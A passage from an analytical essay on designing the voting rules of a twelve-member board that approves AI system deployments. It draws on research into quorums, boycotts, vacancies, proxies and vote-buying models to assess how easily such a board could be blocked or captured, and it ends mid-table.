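Real referendums fit the models fairly well. In 1997, Oregon began requiring half of voters to take part for a local property tax measure to pass, a rule its voters relaxed in 2008. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 such measures, of which 141 failed only because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed even if the extra voters needed to reach the quorum had all turned out and voted no.

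Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, compared all referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in countries that were EU members when the paper was written. They found that a participation quorum, the referendum equivalent of a meeting quorum, increases abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries with and without quorums also differ in other ways, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which theory also predicts.

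Their other paper from that year, *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, points out that quorums can also compromise ballot secrecy. If all the opponents stay at home, anyone who goes to the polls reveals how she will vote. A board that uses secret ballots to protect governors from outside pressure would lose some of that protection whenever a boycott was likely.

### Requiring a minimum number of yes votes

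A charter can remove the incentive to walk out by replacing the meeting quorum with an approval quorum, which is a minimum number of yes votes. Maniquet and Morelli (2013) give the main theoretical argument for this in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*.

Under a participation quorum, an opponent's no vote can change the result in two ways. If the quorum is already met and the reform is just ahead, her vote can defeat it. If turnout is one short of the quorum, her vote can complete the quorum and allow the reform to pass. In a large electorate of uncertain size, the second may be more likely, so she can rationally stay at home. Under an approval quorum, a no vote never counts towards the minimum, so it can't help the reform pass, and voting is always at least as good for her as staying away.

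Maniquet and Morelli show that boycotts can cause mistakes in both directions. A minority can block a reform that most people want by staying at home, as in Italy, where every popular referendum between 1996 and 2011 failed because of low turnout. When most people oppose a reform, they may also stay at home to defeat the quorum, but the reform can pass if its supporters reach the quorum without them. If seven of the twelve governors favour a deployment and the other five stay away, the seven can approve it unanimously, although the full board would have refused it.

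Maniquet and Morelli's main theorem compares the two rules when the designer wants high participation for its own sake. Even then, an approval quorum produces the result she wants in more cases than a participation quorum of the same size, or in the same cases if the quorum is at least half of the electorate. They find that the analysis also holds when a reform needs a supermajority, such as twice as many yes votes as no votes, which is the twelve governors' two-thirds rule.

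An approval quorum still blocks some popular reforms. If the quorum is 40% of the electorate, a reform with 35% in favour and 20% against fails, even though its supporters easily outnumber its opponents and more than half of the electorate has a clear view. With a minimum of seven yes votes, the twelve governors would refuse the deployment that six support and three oppose, whether the opponents stayed or left. The opponents would have no reason to leave the room, but the absence of the three sick governors would still decide the result.

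Suppose the board approves a system only if it gets two-thirds of the votes cast and at least seven yes votes. With 80% attendance, a system with nine supporters is approved 73.8% of the time and one with seven supporters 5.5% of the time. Both figures fall between those for the other two rules. The next table again assumes that each governor is right 70% of the time.

| Rule, with 80% attendance | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Best of the three if R is |
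|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance count, quorum of seven | 63.1% | 1.35% | below 17 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast and at least seven yes | 49.9% | 0.57% | 17 to 47 |
| Seat count of eight | 33.0% | 0.21% | 47 to 157 |

When R is above 157, the board does better to refuse every system than to use any of the three rules. When R is 10, requiring at least seven yes votes makes the board's results worse if absences are random, so the reason to include this requirement in a charter would be to protect against boycotts.

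Not everyone agrees that the two kinds of quorum differ so much. Herrera and Mattozzi report that their analysis also applies to approval quorums, because a party that opposes reform may still decide that campaigning is not worth the money. Maniquet and Morelli accept that the difference largely disappears if parties mobilise voters rather than individuals deciding for themselves. Attending a board meeting takes little effort compared with the importance of the vote, so Maniquet and Morelli's assumption seems closer to the truth for boards.

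Experiments have also given mixed results. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015), in *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, found that participation and approval quorums both reduced turnout and led to boycotts, though the participation quorum did so more. In a second experiment, *What are the best quorum rules?* (2019), the same researchers gave people a small reward for voting, to represent civic duty, and the approval quorum no longer caused boycotts. Governors have a professional duty to vote, so the second experiment is probably the better guide.

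The experiment also used groups of nine, close to the size of a board. The researchers recruited 216 students and ran 48 votes in each group. Before each vote, they randomly assigned each student a side, either change or the status quo, and a cost of voting. The winning side earned money. The researchers tested a participation quorum of four, an approval quorum of three, and a "rejection quorum", under which four votes against change defeated it.

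The participation quorum reduced turnout on the status quo side from 66% to 39% when that side expected to be a clear majority. The table shows how each rule affected the chance that change would win, calculated from the students' behaviour.

| Students for and against change | No quorum | Participation quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 6 against | 11% | 16% | 7% | 4% |
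| 4 for, 5 against | 34% | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| 5 for, 4 against | 66% | 62% | 62% | 48% |
| 6 for, 3 against | 89% | 78% | 85% | 80% |

In every row, the participation quorum raised the chance of the outcome that most of the group opposed. The approval quorum reduced the chance of change by about four percentage points, however the group was divided. The rejection quorum protected the status quo by encouraging opponents of change to vote, and this protection was strongest when the group was almost evenly split.

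Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues recommend a rejection quorum where the aim is to protect a minority. The twelve governors' attendance count already contains a rejection quorum, since five no votes defeat a motion however many of the others attend, but it has no approval quorum. For referendums, the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, considers an approval quorum "considerably preferable" to a participation quorum. *Referendums in Europe* gives its reason, which is that opponents can exploit a participation quorum by calling for abstention, even when they are a small minority.

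### Estimating what the absentees want

Most of this research examines how people respond to a quorum. Bhatt and colleagues start without one and examine when the votes already cast are good enough evidence of what everyone else wants. Their data come from votes on the Polkadot network. Two of the three researchers, Gehrlein and Valkanova, have a professional interest in that system because they work for Parity Technologies, one of its leading developers. Bhatt works for Morpho, a blockchain lending company.

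In one model, a planner wants to follow the majority of a fixed group. Each member has a settled preference, and votes arrive at random times before a deadline. After each batch of votes, the planner can accept, reject or wait. Waiting brings in more of them, but each day of delay leaves the planner worse off.

The best rule depends on the lead, the number of votes cast and the time left. A lead of ten means little if hundreds of people have yet to vote, and settles the matter if only five have. For large groups, Bhatt and colleagues derive an approximate formula. Let d be the lead, s the number of votes so far, and S the number expected by the deadline. The planner should stop when

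(d/s)² / (1/s − 1/S) ≥ 2 ln ρ − 2 ln(ln ρ)

where ρ is the value of a correct decision divided by the cost of one more day. The left side grows as the lead widens or as fewer votes remain to come in. In the paper's main illustration, ρ is 100,000 and the planner expects 159 votes. By this formula, a vote of 54 to 26 is decisive after 80 votes, while 82 to 68 is enough after 150.

Polkadot lets holders of its digital tokens vote on software changes and spending, and the network carries out approved proposals automatically. Bhatt and colleagues collected 1,824 referendums from June 2023 to October 2025 and kept 952 after removing unsuitable ones. They set their rule using the earlier half and tested it on 466 referendums from the later half.

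| Error tolerance | Early decisions that differed from the final majority | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

With a tolerance of 2%, the rule settled the median referendum on day 11 of a 28-day voting period, after about 60% of the eventual voters had taken part. The error rates slightly exceeded the tolerance in the other three cases.

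The errors in the table are differences from the final majority of accounts, with each account counted once. Polkadot gives more weight to people who commit more tokens, and its official outcome disagreed with the majority of accounts in about 17% of referendums. The test therefore shows that early votes predict later ones, but not that the new rule would have reproduced Polkadot's decisions. It also replays votes that people cast under the existing rule. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that under the new rule a minority might change when it votes, for instance by waiting until the required lead has fallen.

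Several parts of the model don't suit a deployment board. It gives equal weight to correct acceptances and correct rejections, but in a deployment vote one kind of mistake is usually much worse than the other. The required lead falls to zero at the deadline, so a bare majority would then be enough to release a system. The large-group formula is also unreliable for twelve people.

The model's exact formula works for a group of any size, though, and it shows how much we can learn about the full board from a small meeting. The results below assume that, before the meeting, every number of supporters from zero to twelve is equally likely, and that absences are unrelated to governors' views. They use a target of eight governors instead of a majority. Every vote listed passes under the attendance count.

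| Vote at the meeting | Chance that at least eight of the twelve are in favour |
|---|---|
| 5 to 2 | 75.1% |
| 6 to 1 | 96.8% |
| 6 to 2 | 88.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 68.5% |
| 7 to 2 | 96.5% |
| 7 to 3 | 87.2% |

After a vote of five to two, there is a one-in-four chance that the full board would have refused. For 95% confidence in the full board's support, a charter would have to require one more yes vote than a two-thirds majority at every meeting of seven to ten governors. This is a sensible correction for illness and travel, but it doesn't help with a walkout, because the calculation assumes that the absentees are like the other governors.

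### Boycotts and empty seats in three institutions

In January 1950, the Soviet Union began boycotting the UN Security Council because the Council would not give China's seat to the new communist government. The UN Charter required seven votes from the Council's eleven members for a substantive decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", and the Soviet Union was a permanent member.

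North Korea invaded the South that June. With the Soviet delegate absent, the Council recommended, with exactly the seven votes it needed, that UN members help South Korea. The Soviet Union argued that the decision was invalid without its agreement, but the Council treated it as valid despite the absence. The Soviet delegate returned in August and could use the veto again.

The Security Council needed seven votes in favour however many members attended, so absences made that number harder to reach. But in practice, a member with a veto had to attend and vote no to use it. A charter that gives any governor a veto should specify whether she can use it by staying away. One proposal for an international AI project might in effect give the United States such a veto.

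The US National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and a legal quorum of three. At the end of 2007, when vacancies were about to reduce it to two members, the Board delegated its powers to a group of three, one of whom left within days. The other two went on to decide almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the two members had no authority to do so.

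The Board could reconsider its old cases, but a deployment board might not be able to undo an approval found invalid two years later, because the system would already be in use. Someone should therefore have to certify a valid quorum before the developer receives permission, and the charter should bar a shrinking board from handing its powers to a smaller group.

The Board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed one of its three remaining members. Apart from brief periods when courts reinstated her, it could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed two new members that December. This gave it three members, the minimum for a quorum, with one member's term ending in August 2026. An official who can dismiss members or decline to replace them can stop such a board from acting without needing any of its votes.

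Raising a quorum while seats are empty can leave a body with too few members to meet it, as happened at Taiwan's Constitutional Court. The court has fifteen seats, but seven justices' terms ended in October 2024. At the time, a ruling needed two-thirds of the sitting justices to take part and more than half of them to agree. In December 2024, the opposition-controlled legislature passed an amendment requiring at least ten justices to take part and nine to agree before the court could strike down a law. The legislature then rejected all seven of the president's nominees, and seven more in July 2025, which left the court with eight justices, two short of the quorum.

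In December 2025, five of the court's eight judges ruled that the amendment was unconstitutional, while the other three refused to take part. Five is below the amendment's minimum of ten. It is also below two-thirds of eight, so the ruling satisfies the old rule only if the three who refused don't count as part of the court. Opposition parties rejected the ruling as invalid. The court had to rule on its own quorum while the number of judges needed for a valid ruling was in dispute. A deployment board could face the same problem unless its charter names an outside body to settle such disputes.

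Vacancies also make it easier to block approval on the twelve-member board. If approval takes eight votes however many seats are filled, each empty seat reduces the number of governors needed to block by one. With three vacancies, two governors can prevent any approval, and with five, the board cannot approve anything. Five vacancies would also stop the board from withdrawing a system already in use, if withdrawal needed eight votes as well.

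Calculating two-thirds from the filled seats keeps vacancies from paralysing the board, but it lets whoever appoints governors lower the number of votes required by leaving seats empty. With six seats filled, four votes would be enough. A charter can instead keep the fixed threshold, set a deadline for filling each vacancy and let a second body appoint someone if the usual appointer misses it.

### Alternates, proxies and deadlines

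An alternate is a named substitute who votes when a governor can't. Suppose each governor has an alternate who shares her view of the system and is available 80% of the time. The chance that someone fills the seat rises from 80% to 96%. Under the seat count, a system with nine supporters is then approved 95.2% of the time instead of 43.6%, while a system with seven supporters still can't be approved.

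Alternates also reduce errors when governors are fallible. If every alternate is right 70% of the time, a board using the seat count approves 64.7% of safe systems and 0.72% of unsafe ones. Without alternates, a board using the attendance count approves slightly fewer safe systems and almost twice as many unsafe ones. With R at 10, the expected loss falls to 0.34, the lowest of any arrangement considered here for a board with 80% attendance.

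Using alternates depends on having twelve more people who understand the evidence. An alternate who first sees the safety report on the morning of the vote will probably be less accurate than the governor she replaces. Alternates therefore need the same documents and briefings as governors throughout the year. They also need the same rules on conflicts of interest, since an outsider could try to influence them too. The charter should fix who replaces whom, so that neither a governor nor the chair can choose a substitute after seeing how the vote is likely to go.

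Under proxy voting, an absent governor authorises a colleague to cast her vote. If she gives written instructions, the vote still reflects her own judgement, but she has to decide before the discussion. In Goeree and Yariv's experiment, discussion improved groups' decisions under every voting rule tested, so the board loses some of that benefit when she decides beforehand. Her instructions can also go out of date if the developer presents new test results at the meeting.

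A proxy is more dangerous when the colleague who holds it can decide how to vote. A governor who holds four proxies has five votes and can block a deployment alone. Two governors who each hold three proxies have eight votes between them and can approve one. The extra votes only repeat the holder's opinion, including any mistake in it. If a charter allows proxies, it could limit each governor to one, require voting instructions and exclude proxies from the quorum. Letting absent governors join by secure video link would make most proxies unnecessary.

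A board that misses its quorum can also meet again, but this affects the two counting rules differently. Suppose attendance varies independently from one meeting to the next, no governor changes her mind, and the chair can call up to three meetings. Under the seat count, a system with nine supporters has an 82.1% chance of approval, and one with seven supporters still has none. Under the attendance count, the system with seven supporters has a 41.9% chance of being approved at least once, because its supporters need only one meeting that enough opponents miss.

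If the required majority is calculated from the governors present, a board that has validly refused a deployment should not vote on it again until the developer produces new evidence. The charter should set the dates of repeat meetings in advance, or a chair who supports the deployment could choose a day that suits its supporters.

Keeping the vote open for several days solves much of the problem. If a governor has an independent 20% chance of being unavailable each day, she has a 0.8% chance of missing all of a three-day vote. A system with nine supporters then passes the seat count 99.8% of the time. In practice, someone who is ill on Monday is often still ill on Wednesday, so a long voting period and alternates work better together. Governors should discuss the evidence before voting opens, and the board should keep the running total secret until voting closes so that nobody can time her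 vote to suit the count.

A long voting period is unsuitable for an emergency. If a system already in use starts causing harm, it is better to let a small group suspend it briefly than to wait three days for absent governors.

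## How much does it cost to capture enough governors?

Under the seat count, an outsider needs to control eight of the twelve governors to force an approval and five to block one. The cost of those votes depends on more than their number, because a governor who thinks her vote won't matter may sell it cheaply. In some models, a board of twelve costs less to capture than a single decision-maker.

### The odds of capturing eight governors, or five

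Suppose an outsider has a 20% chance of capturing each of the twelve governors, independently of the others. The outsider then has a 0.06% chance of capturing at least eight, enough to force approval, and a 7.3% chance of capturing at least five, enough to block it. If approval took nine votes, the chance of forcing it would fall to 0.006% and the chance of blocking it would rise to 20.5%.

An outsider usually doesn't need to capture eight governors to get the eight votes required for approval, because some of the others may vote yes by mistake. Suppose each governor has a 20% chance of being captured, captured governors always vote yes, and the rest judge a system correctly 70% of the time. Each governor then votes yes on an unsafe system with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the board approves 9.9% of unsafe systems, compared with 0.95% without capture. Requiring ten votes would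 reduce this to 0.65%, but the board would refuse 58% of safe systems.

If the outsider wants a refusal, captured governors vote no. The board then approves 33.0% of safe systems, the same share as when absences are random and attendance is 80%.

All these figures depend on each governor being captured independently of the others. This isn't the case if one person appoints several governors, because an outsider who controls that person may control every seat she fills. In the table below, the outsider has a 20% chance of capturing each appointer, and captured appointers choose only governors who will do what the outsider wants.

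| Appointers | Governors each appoints | Chance of controlling at least eight | Chance of controlling at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 6 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 4 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.06% | 7.3% |

The outsider controls 2.4 governors on average in every row, but a forced approval is more than 300 times as likely with one appointer as with twelve. With two appointers, capturing either is enough to block. With three, the outsider has to capture two to achieve anything, because four governors are one short of a blocking minority. A charter should therefore prevent anyone from appointing five or more governors. Long terms and protection from dismissal also help, since a governor who no longer needs her appointer's approval has less reason to obey.

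### Paying for pivotal votes

An outsider who can't choose the governors may try to pay them. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows how this can cost almost nothing. In its example, three neighbours jointly own a green area, and a developer who plans to cover it with houses offers a very low price. The sale needs two yes votes. It would leave all three neighbours worse off, so they would normally refuse.

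Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss of the green area if her yes vote is pivotal. Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour 100 pounds. The table shows what one neighbour gains or loses.

| How the other two vote | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | +0.01 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −100 + 100 + 0.01 = +0.01 |
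| Both yes | −100 | −100 + 0.01 = −99.99 |

Voting yes leaves each of the three neighbours a penny better off whatever the others do, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then pivotal, and the developer gets the land after paying three pennies in bribes, whereas a single owner would have demanded the full 100 pounds. Talking beforehand doesn't save the neighbours, because each still gains a penny by breaking any promise to vote no.

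The outsider could make this offer to nine of the twelve governors. If all nine vote yes, the motion would still have passed if any one of them had voted no, so the outsider owes nine pennies. Dal Bó proves that the method works under any majority rule short of unanimity. Raising the threshold from seven votes to eleven would add only four pennies to the cost. At a threshold of twelve, the motion needs every vote, so the outsider must cover the full losses of all twelve governors.

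### What raises the price

Dal Bó assumes that the outsider keeps its promises and can base each payment on how everyone voted. He also assumes that members care about the result but not about how they vote, and that they can't make binding agreements with each other. Capture becomes more expensive when he relaxes these assumptions. In the table, L is a member's loss if the proposal passes, and a is the harm to her from voting yes, such as guilt or damage to her reputation.

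| Change to the model | Price for three neighbours | Price for twelve governors, threshold of eight |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider can pay only for a yes vote or for the result | 2L | 8L |
| Voting yes has a personal cost | the lower of 3a and 2(L + a) | the lower of 9a and 8(L + a) |
| Members can penalise each other for voting yes | up to the outsider's whole gain | up to the outsider's whole gain |

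The last column extends his reasoning to the board. In his general formula for personal costs, the outsider pays every member, but paying nine is enough here because no vote is pivotal once nine governors vote yes.

Simple offers cost more because the payment doesn't depend on whether a vote is pivotal. An outsider who wants to be certain of winning has to pay eight governors as if each were casting the deciding vote. The threshold then affects the price again, since each extra vote required adds L.

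Personal costs make capture more expensive because a governor bears them even when her vote changes nothing. If L is 10 and a is 3, the outsider has to pay 27 instead of a few pennies. This is still far below the 120 that the twelve governors would lose in total.

A few honest governors can make more difference. If a fraction f of the members will never take a bribe, Dal Bó shows that a threshold of 1 − f is enough to end free capture. Suppose four of the twelve governors are incorruptible and oppose the deployment. At a threshold of eight, the outsider needs all eight of the others, so each of them is pivotal and can demand full compensation. At a threshold of seven, the outsider would have a spare vote and could capture the board for almost nothing. This is a good argument for a two-thirds threshold, but only if the board has at least four such governors.

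Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly, after hearing the offers, on whether to require unanimity for the proposal. They would have reason to require it, because unanimity makes every vote pivotal, so an outsider could no longer capture the board for free. If seven of the twelve governors had to support the switch to unanimity, an outsider could still win by fully compensating six of them to oppose it. If any one governor could demand unanimity, the outsider would have to compensate all twelve, but one stubborn governor could then veto any deployment.

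### Approaching governors one at a time

Simpler offers can be almost as cheap as payments based on pivotal votes, which may seem too elaborate for a real bribe. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2019) models a leader who approaches members one by one and promises each a payment if the proposal comes to a vote. If the first governor refuses, eleven others remain and the leader still needs only eight. Her refusal would only delay the proposal, so she accepts a tiny payment if a short delay is worth little to her, and the next governor is in the same position.

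Unlike Dal Bó's method, this one works only if the leader would gain more from the proposal than the eight least-opposed governors would lose in total. Otherwise, the governors don't believe the leader would buy the remaining votes, so refusing is no longer pointless. A leader who pays immediately can sometimes get around this limit by compensating the first few governors in full. Since that money can't be recovered, the leader then has an incentive to buy the remaining votes, which become cheap.

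Chen and Zápal give an example of such a trade in which President Lyndon Johnson won Congressman Charles Halleck's support for the Civil Rights Act by offering a NASA research facility at Purdue University, in Halleck's home state. The example suggests that an inducement need not be cash or go to the member personally, and that its purpose may be good. A developer could similarly offer to fund a laboratory at a governor's university, which would be much harder to prohibit than a bribe.

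### When the outsider doesn't know what a vote is worth

In Dal Bó's model, the outsider knows how much each member would lose. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) assumes that only each member knows their own loss, and that the buyer can pay members only for their own yes votes. The buyer wants to be certain of winning, even in the equilibrium that is worst for it.

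In their example, three members vote and two yes votes are enough. Each member's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer pays only two members, each knows her vote is pivotal if the other votes yes, so the buyer must offer each of them 1, the largest possible loss, for a total of 2.

Paying all three is cheaper:

1. Suppose each member votes yes if her loss is below some cutoff v. Because losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each votes yes with probability v.
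2. A member is pivotal if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has probability 2v(1 − v).
3. A member whose loss is exactly v therefore expects a yes vote to cost her v × 2v(1 − v). The cutoff can last only if this equals the bribe.
4. The expected cost is highest when v is 2/3, where it is 8/27. If the bribe is slightly higher, no cutoff can last, and all three members vote yes whatever their losses.

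Bribing three members costs 3 × 8/27 = 8/9 in total, less than half the cost of bribing two. The third bribe makes each member less likely to cast the deciding vote, so each accepts a smaller bribe.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that, when bribes are equal and members with equal losses vote alike, the cheapest way to win m votes on a board of n is to bribe at least 3m/2 − 1 members, or all n if that is fewer. A buyer who needs eight of twelve votes must therefore offer at least eleven bribes. The buyer should offer more bribes when members' losses vary more widely, and should pay all twelve governors if losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

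They also find that raising the threshold makes capture more expensive if approval already requires more than half the votes. The table applies their formulas to the twelve governors. The last column assumes governors want the system and would each lose between 0 and 1 if the board refused it.

| Threshold | Buying approval, everyone votes at once | Buying approval, governors vote in turn | Buying refusal, everyone votes at once |
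|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| 8 | 1.91 | 2.40 | 1.14 |
| 9 | 2.32 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.96 | 4.00 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 4.22 | 6.00 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.38 |

At a threshold of eight, capturing enough governors to secure an approval costs 1.91, although the twelve governors would lose a combined 6 on average. Raising the threshold to nine makes an approval 22% more expensive and a refusal 17% cheaper.

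Voting in turn makes a board of this size more expensive to capture. But it can make larger boards cheaper to capture, because early voters accept their bribes and rely on later voters to stop the proposal. With 24 governors and a threshold of 16, buying an approval costs 2.73 if they vote simultaneously and 2.67 if they vote in turn.

The discount depends on governors being unsure of each other's losses. If all three members in the example were known to lose exactly 0.5, a buyer who paid each of them 0.25 might not win, because the members could settle on one voting yes and two voting no, and neither of those two would gain by switching. The buyer would then do best to pay two members 0.5 each.

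### Does a larger board cost more to capture?

Adding governors raises the price of capturing a board only if the threshold rises too. In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, capturing a board of 8 that must be unanimous costs 8. Adding four governors while keeping the threshold at 8 cuts the price to 1.91, because the outsider no longer needs every vote. Doubling both numbers, from 8 of 12 to 16 of 24, raises the price by only 43%.

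Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, make the strongest case for enlarging a committee to protect it from capture. In their basic model, every expert knows exactly how good a project is, so one honest expert would be enough. The only reason to appoint more is to make bribery too expensive. The best committee in this model requires a unanimous vote, because members whose votes an outsider doesn't need add nothing to the cost of bribing the committee.

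When members vary in how corruptible they are, a larger board is harder to bribe for two reasons. The outsider has more people to pay, and the board is more likely to include someone who is hard to corrupt. Name-Correa and Yildirim measure corruptibility by how much weight an expert gives to money compared with the project's value to society. In one of their examples, a committee of five is enough to deter bribery when corruptibility varies between experts, but it would take 25 if every expert had the average corruptibility.

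Threats are harder to deter than bribes, because an outsider that wins the vote has to pay the bribes it promised but doesn't have to carry out its threats. In the same example, if the outsider can threaten members with harm worth as much as its own gain from approval, the committee has to grow from five members to eight. Protecting governors and their families may be cheaper than appointing three more.

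Requiring governors to justify their votes allows a smaller committee. If defending a bad project is three times as bad for a member as the harm the project does, three experts are enough instead of five. This supports requiring a written explanation for each yes vote, provided someone reads the explanations critically.

Name-Correa and Yildirim also examine keeping the members' names secret, so that an outsider has to bribe every possible expert. Secrecy is difficult for a standing board of well-known governors, but a board could instead draw its voters from a larger pool shortly before the meeting. Olympic boxing and figure skating have used a similar method, in which a computer secretly selects which judges' marks count.

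The weakness of this defence is that it relies on unanimity. In this model, informed and honest experts never disagree about whether a project is good, so unanimity causes no deadlock. If each governor were right 70% of the time, a unanimity rule would block almost every safe system. If learning about the project takes effort, only one expert does it, and the others vote yes and leave the decision to her. They still protect her from bribery, because the outsider doesn't know which expert to bribe, but a deployment board also needs its governors to examine the evidence.

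### Rival buyers

Free capture in Dal Bó's model disappears if another outsider makes competing offers, though it can survive if even a small cost discourages rivals from bidding. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies two buyers who make offers in turn, with the loser always getting a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. It shows that buying more votes than necessary can be cheaper than buying just enough.

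Suppose a developer wants the board to approve its system, and a competitor will spend up to 100 to stop it. Assume for simplicity that the governors care only about money and side with whoever pays them more. To block approval, the competitor has to reduce the yes votes to seven, so the developer must pay the governors enough that doing this would cost the competitor at least 100.

| Governors the developer pays | Votes the competitor must win back | Payment to each governor | Total cost |
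|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 100 | 800 |
| 9 | 2 | 50 | 450 |
| 10 | 3 | 33.3 | 333 |
| 11 | 4 | 25 | 275 |
| 12 | 5 | 20 | 240 |

Paying all twelve governors is cheapest and costs the developer 2.4 times what its competitor is willing to spend, or three times if the threshold were nine. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (2000), Banks found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when a bare majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and repaired the condition by adding an assumption. The correction doesn't affect the finding that a larger coalition can be cheaper.

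Morgan and Várdy (2011), in *On the buyability of voting bodies*, find that a larger voting body is harder to buy when there is one buyer but may be easier to buy when several compete.

A board can't rely on a developer's opponents to protect it from capture. Dal Bó points out that a regulated company is usually better placed than consumers to lobby its regulator. The people an unsafe AI system might harm are scattered, as consumers are, and may not know that anyone has approached the board. A competing developer has money and information, but it may oppose a safe system just as strongly as an unsafe one.

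### Secret or recorded votes

A secret ballot prevents an outsider from checking how the governors it paid voted. The outsider can still offer to pay governors if the board approves the system, but it can't tell which votes were pivotal. In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, the price of an approval at a threshold of eight rises from 1.91 to 8, because the outsider has to offer each of eight governors enough to cover the largest possible loss.

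Secrecy also protects a governor who votes for a bad system from personal blame. To compare the two effects, Dal Bó assumes that the public can remove members who voted for a bad proposal if votes are public, but replaces everyone if votes are secret, because it knows only that the proposal passed. With L at 10 and a at 3, where a is now a governor's loss from being removed from office, capturing the twelve governors costs 104 under a secret ballot and 27 with recorded votes. Recorded votes are as expensive to buy as secret ones only if a is at least eight times L.

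When members care enough about losing office, Dal Bó prefers recorded votes, because they allow the public to keep honest members and remove corrupt ones. He advises secrecy unless the pressure on members is strong and well informed. This would explain why, when he wrote, the European Central Bank, whose members might face pressure from their own countries, kept votes secret, while the Bank of England made them public. A deployment board may resemble the European Central Bank. If governments or companies appoint the governors and can decline to reappoint them, a public record lets an appointer punish anyone who votes against its wishes.

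Morgan and Várdy are less optimistic than Dal Bó about secrecy. They find that it works well against competing buyers but much less well against a single buyer. The findings probably differ because voters in Morgan and Várdy's model care about how they vote rather than whether they change the result. A buyer therefore has no cheap non-pivotal votes to exploit, and secrecy has less to prevent.

The published result can also weaken a secret ballot. If the board announces a vote of twelve to nothing, everyone knows how each governor voted. The working-paper version of *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* finds that voting bodies are uniquely at risk when buyers can base payments on both individual votes and vote shares. A board that votes secretly should therefore announce only whether it approved the system, and prevent governors from photographing their ballots. An independent auditor could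 keep the full record in case someone later alleges bribery.

### Evidence from real committees

The results about vote buying are theorems, so they hold whenever their assumptions do, but they don't show how often real outsiders behave as the theorems assume. Name-Correa and Yildirim mention several cases of suspected or alleged capture. Prosecutors indicted several senior officials of FIFA, football's world governing body, after allegations of bribery and vote-rigging over its choice of hosts for the 2018 and 2022 World Cups. At the 2016 Olympics, organisers removed several boxing referees and judges after suspicious results.

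One member of the International Olympic Committee reportedly claimed that at least 5% to 7% of its members had taken or solicited bribes from cities that wanted to host the Games. If each of the twelve governors independently had a 6% chance of being corrupt, the chance of at least one corrupt governor would be 52%, but the chance of five would be only 0.04%. The 6% figure is based on one person's estimate for a very different body. None of these cases shows whether anyone made payments depend on pivotal votes, or how a different threshold would have changed the price.

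There is more data on money in politics, but it is hard to interpret. The economist Gordon Tullock asked why groups spend so little on influencing American politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. Dal Bó reports that, for certain interest groups, the benefits were worth roughly 10,000 times what the groups spent. His model offers an explanation, because in it an outsider may get a valuable decision while paying almost nothing. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue instead that campaign contributions are mostly a way of taking part in politics, not of buying policy. Small payments may therefore mean that capture is cheap or that little of it is happening.

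Voting records can't establish whether a board was captured either. Under Dal Bó's scheme, a captured board of twelve with a threshold of eight could approve a system by any vote from 9–3 to 12–0, and so could an honest board. Investigators would need to examine governors' finances, future jobs and contacts with developers, and might still miss a promise that never had to be paid.

### Capture through the design of tests

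A developer can also influence governors without giving them anything, by choosing which tests to run. Even an honest test can mislead all the governors at once, but a developer can design one to win votes. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study this kind of influence and note that company boards typically depend on reports commissioned by the chief executive. In their model, the voters see the test's design and results and interpret them correctly, so the developer can't lie or hide anything.

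In the paper's main example, three voters are deciding on a proposal that benefits one of them and harms the other two. The example also applies to the twelve governors if four represent each of three regions. Suppose an AI system will help one region and harm the other two, and each region is equally likely to benefit. A governor values the benefit to her region at 1.1 and the harm at −1.

With no test, every governor expects a result of (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3, so all twelve vote no. If a test identified the region that benefits, the eight governors from the other two would vote no. The developer instead runs a test that rules out only one of the two regions that won't benefit. The eight governors from the remaining two regions now each have an even chance of benefiting and expect a result of (1.1 − 1)/2 = +0.05, so they all vote yes.

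Whatever the test finds, eight governors will favour the system, so the board always approves it, even though all twelve had expected it to be bad for them. With a threshold of nine, the method fails because the developer would need votes from all three regions, and at least one region would always expect to lose.

Alonso and Câmara prove that, under simple majority, this kind of influence never makes a majority of voters better off and can make them worse off. It can harm voters even when they would all agree if they knew the facts. Raising the threshold can improve both the evidence and the decision, because the developer has to persuade governors who are harder to convince.

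For example, suppose half of all systems are unsafe. Every governor would approve a system she knew to be safe, but governors differ in how confident they need to be. The developer's best test passes every safe system and as many unsafe ones as possible without losing the last vote needed to reach the threshold.

| Threshold | Confidence that the deciding governor needs | Unsafe systems that pass the test |
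|---|---|---|
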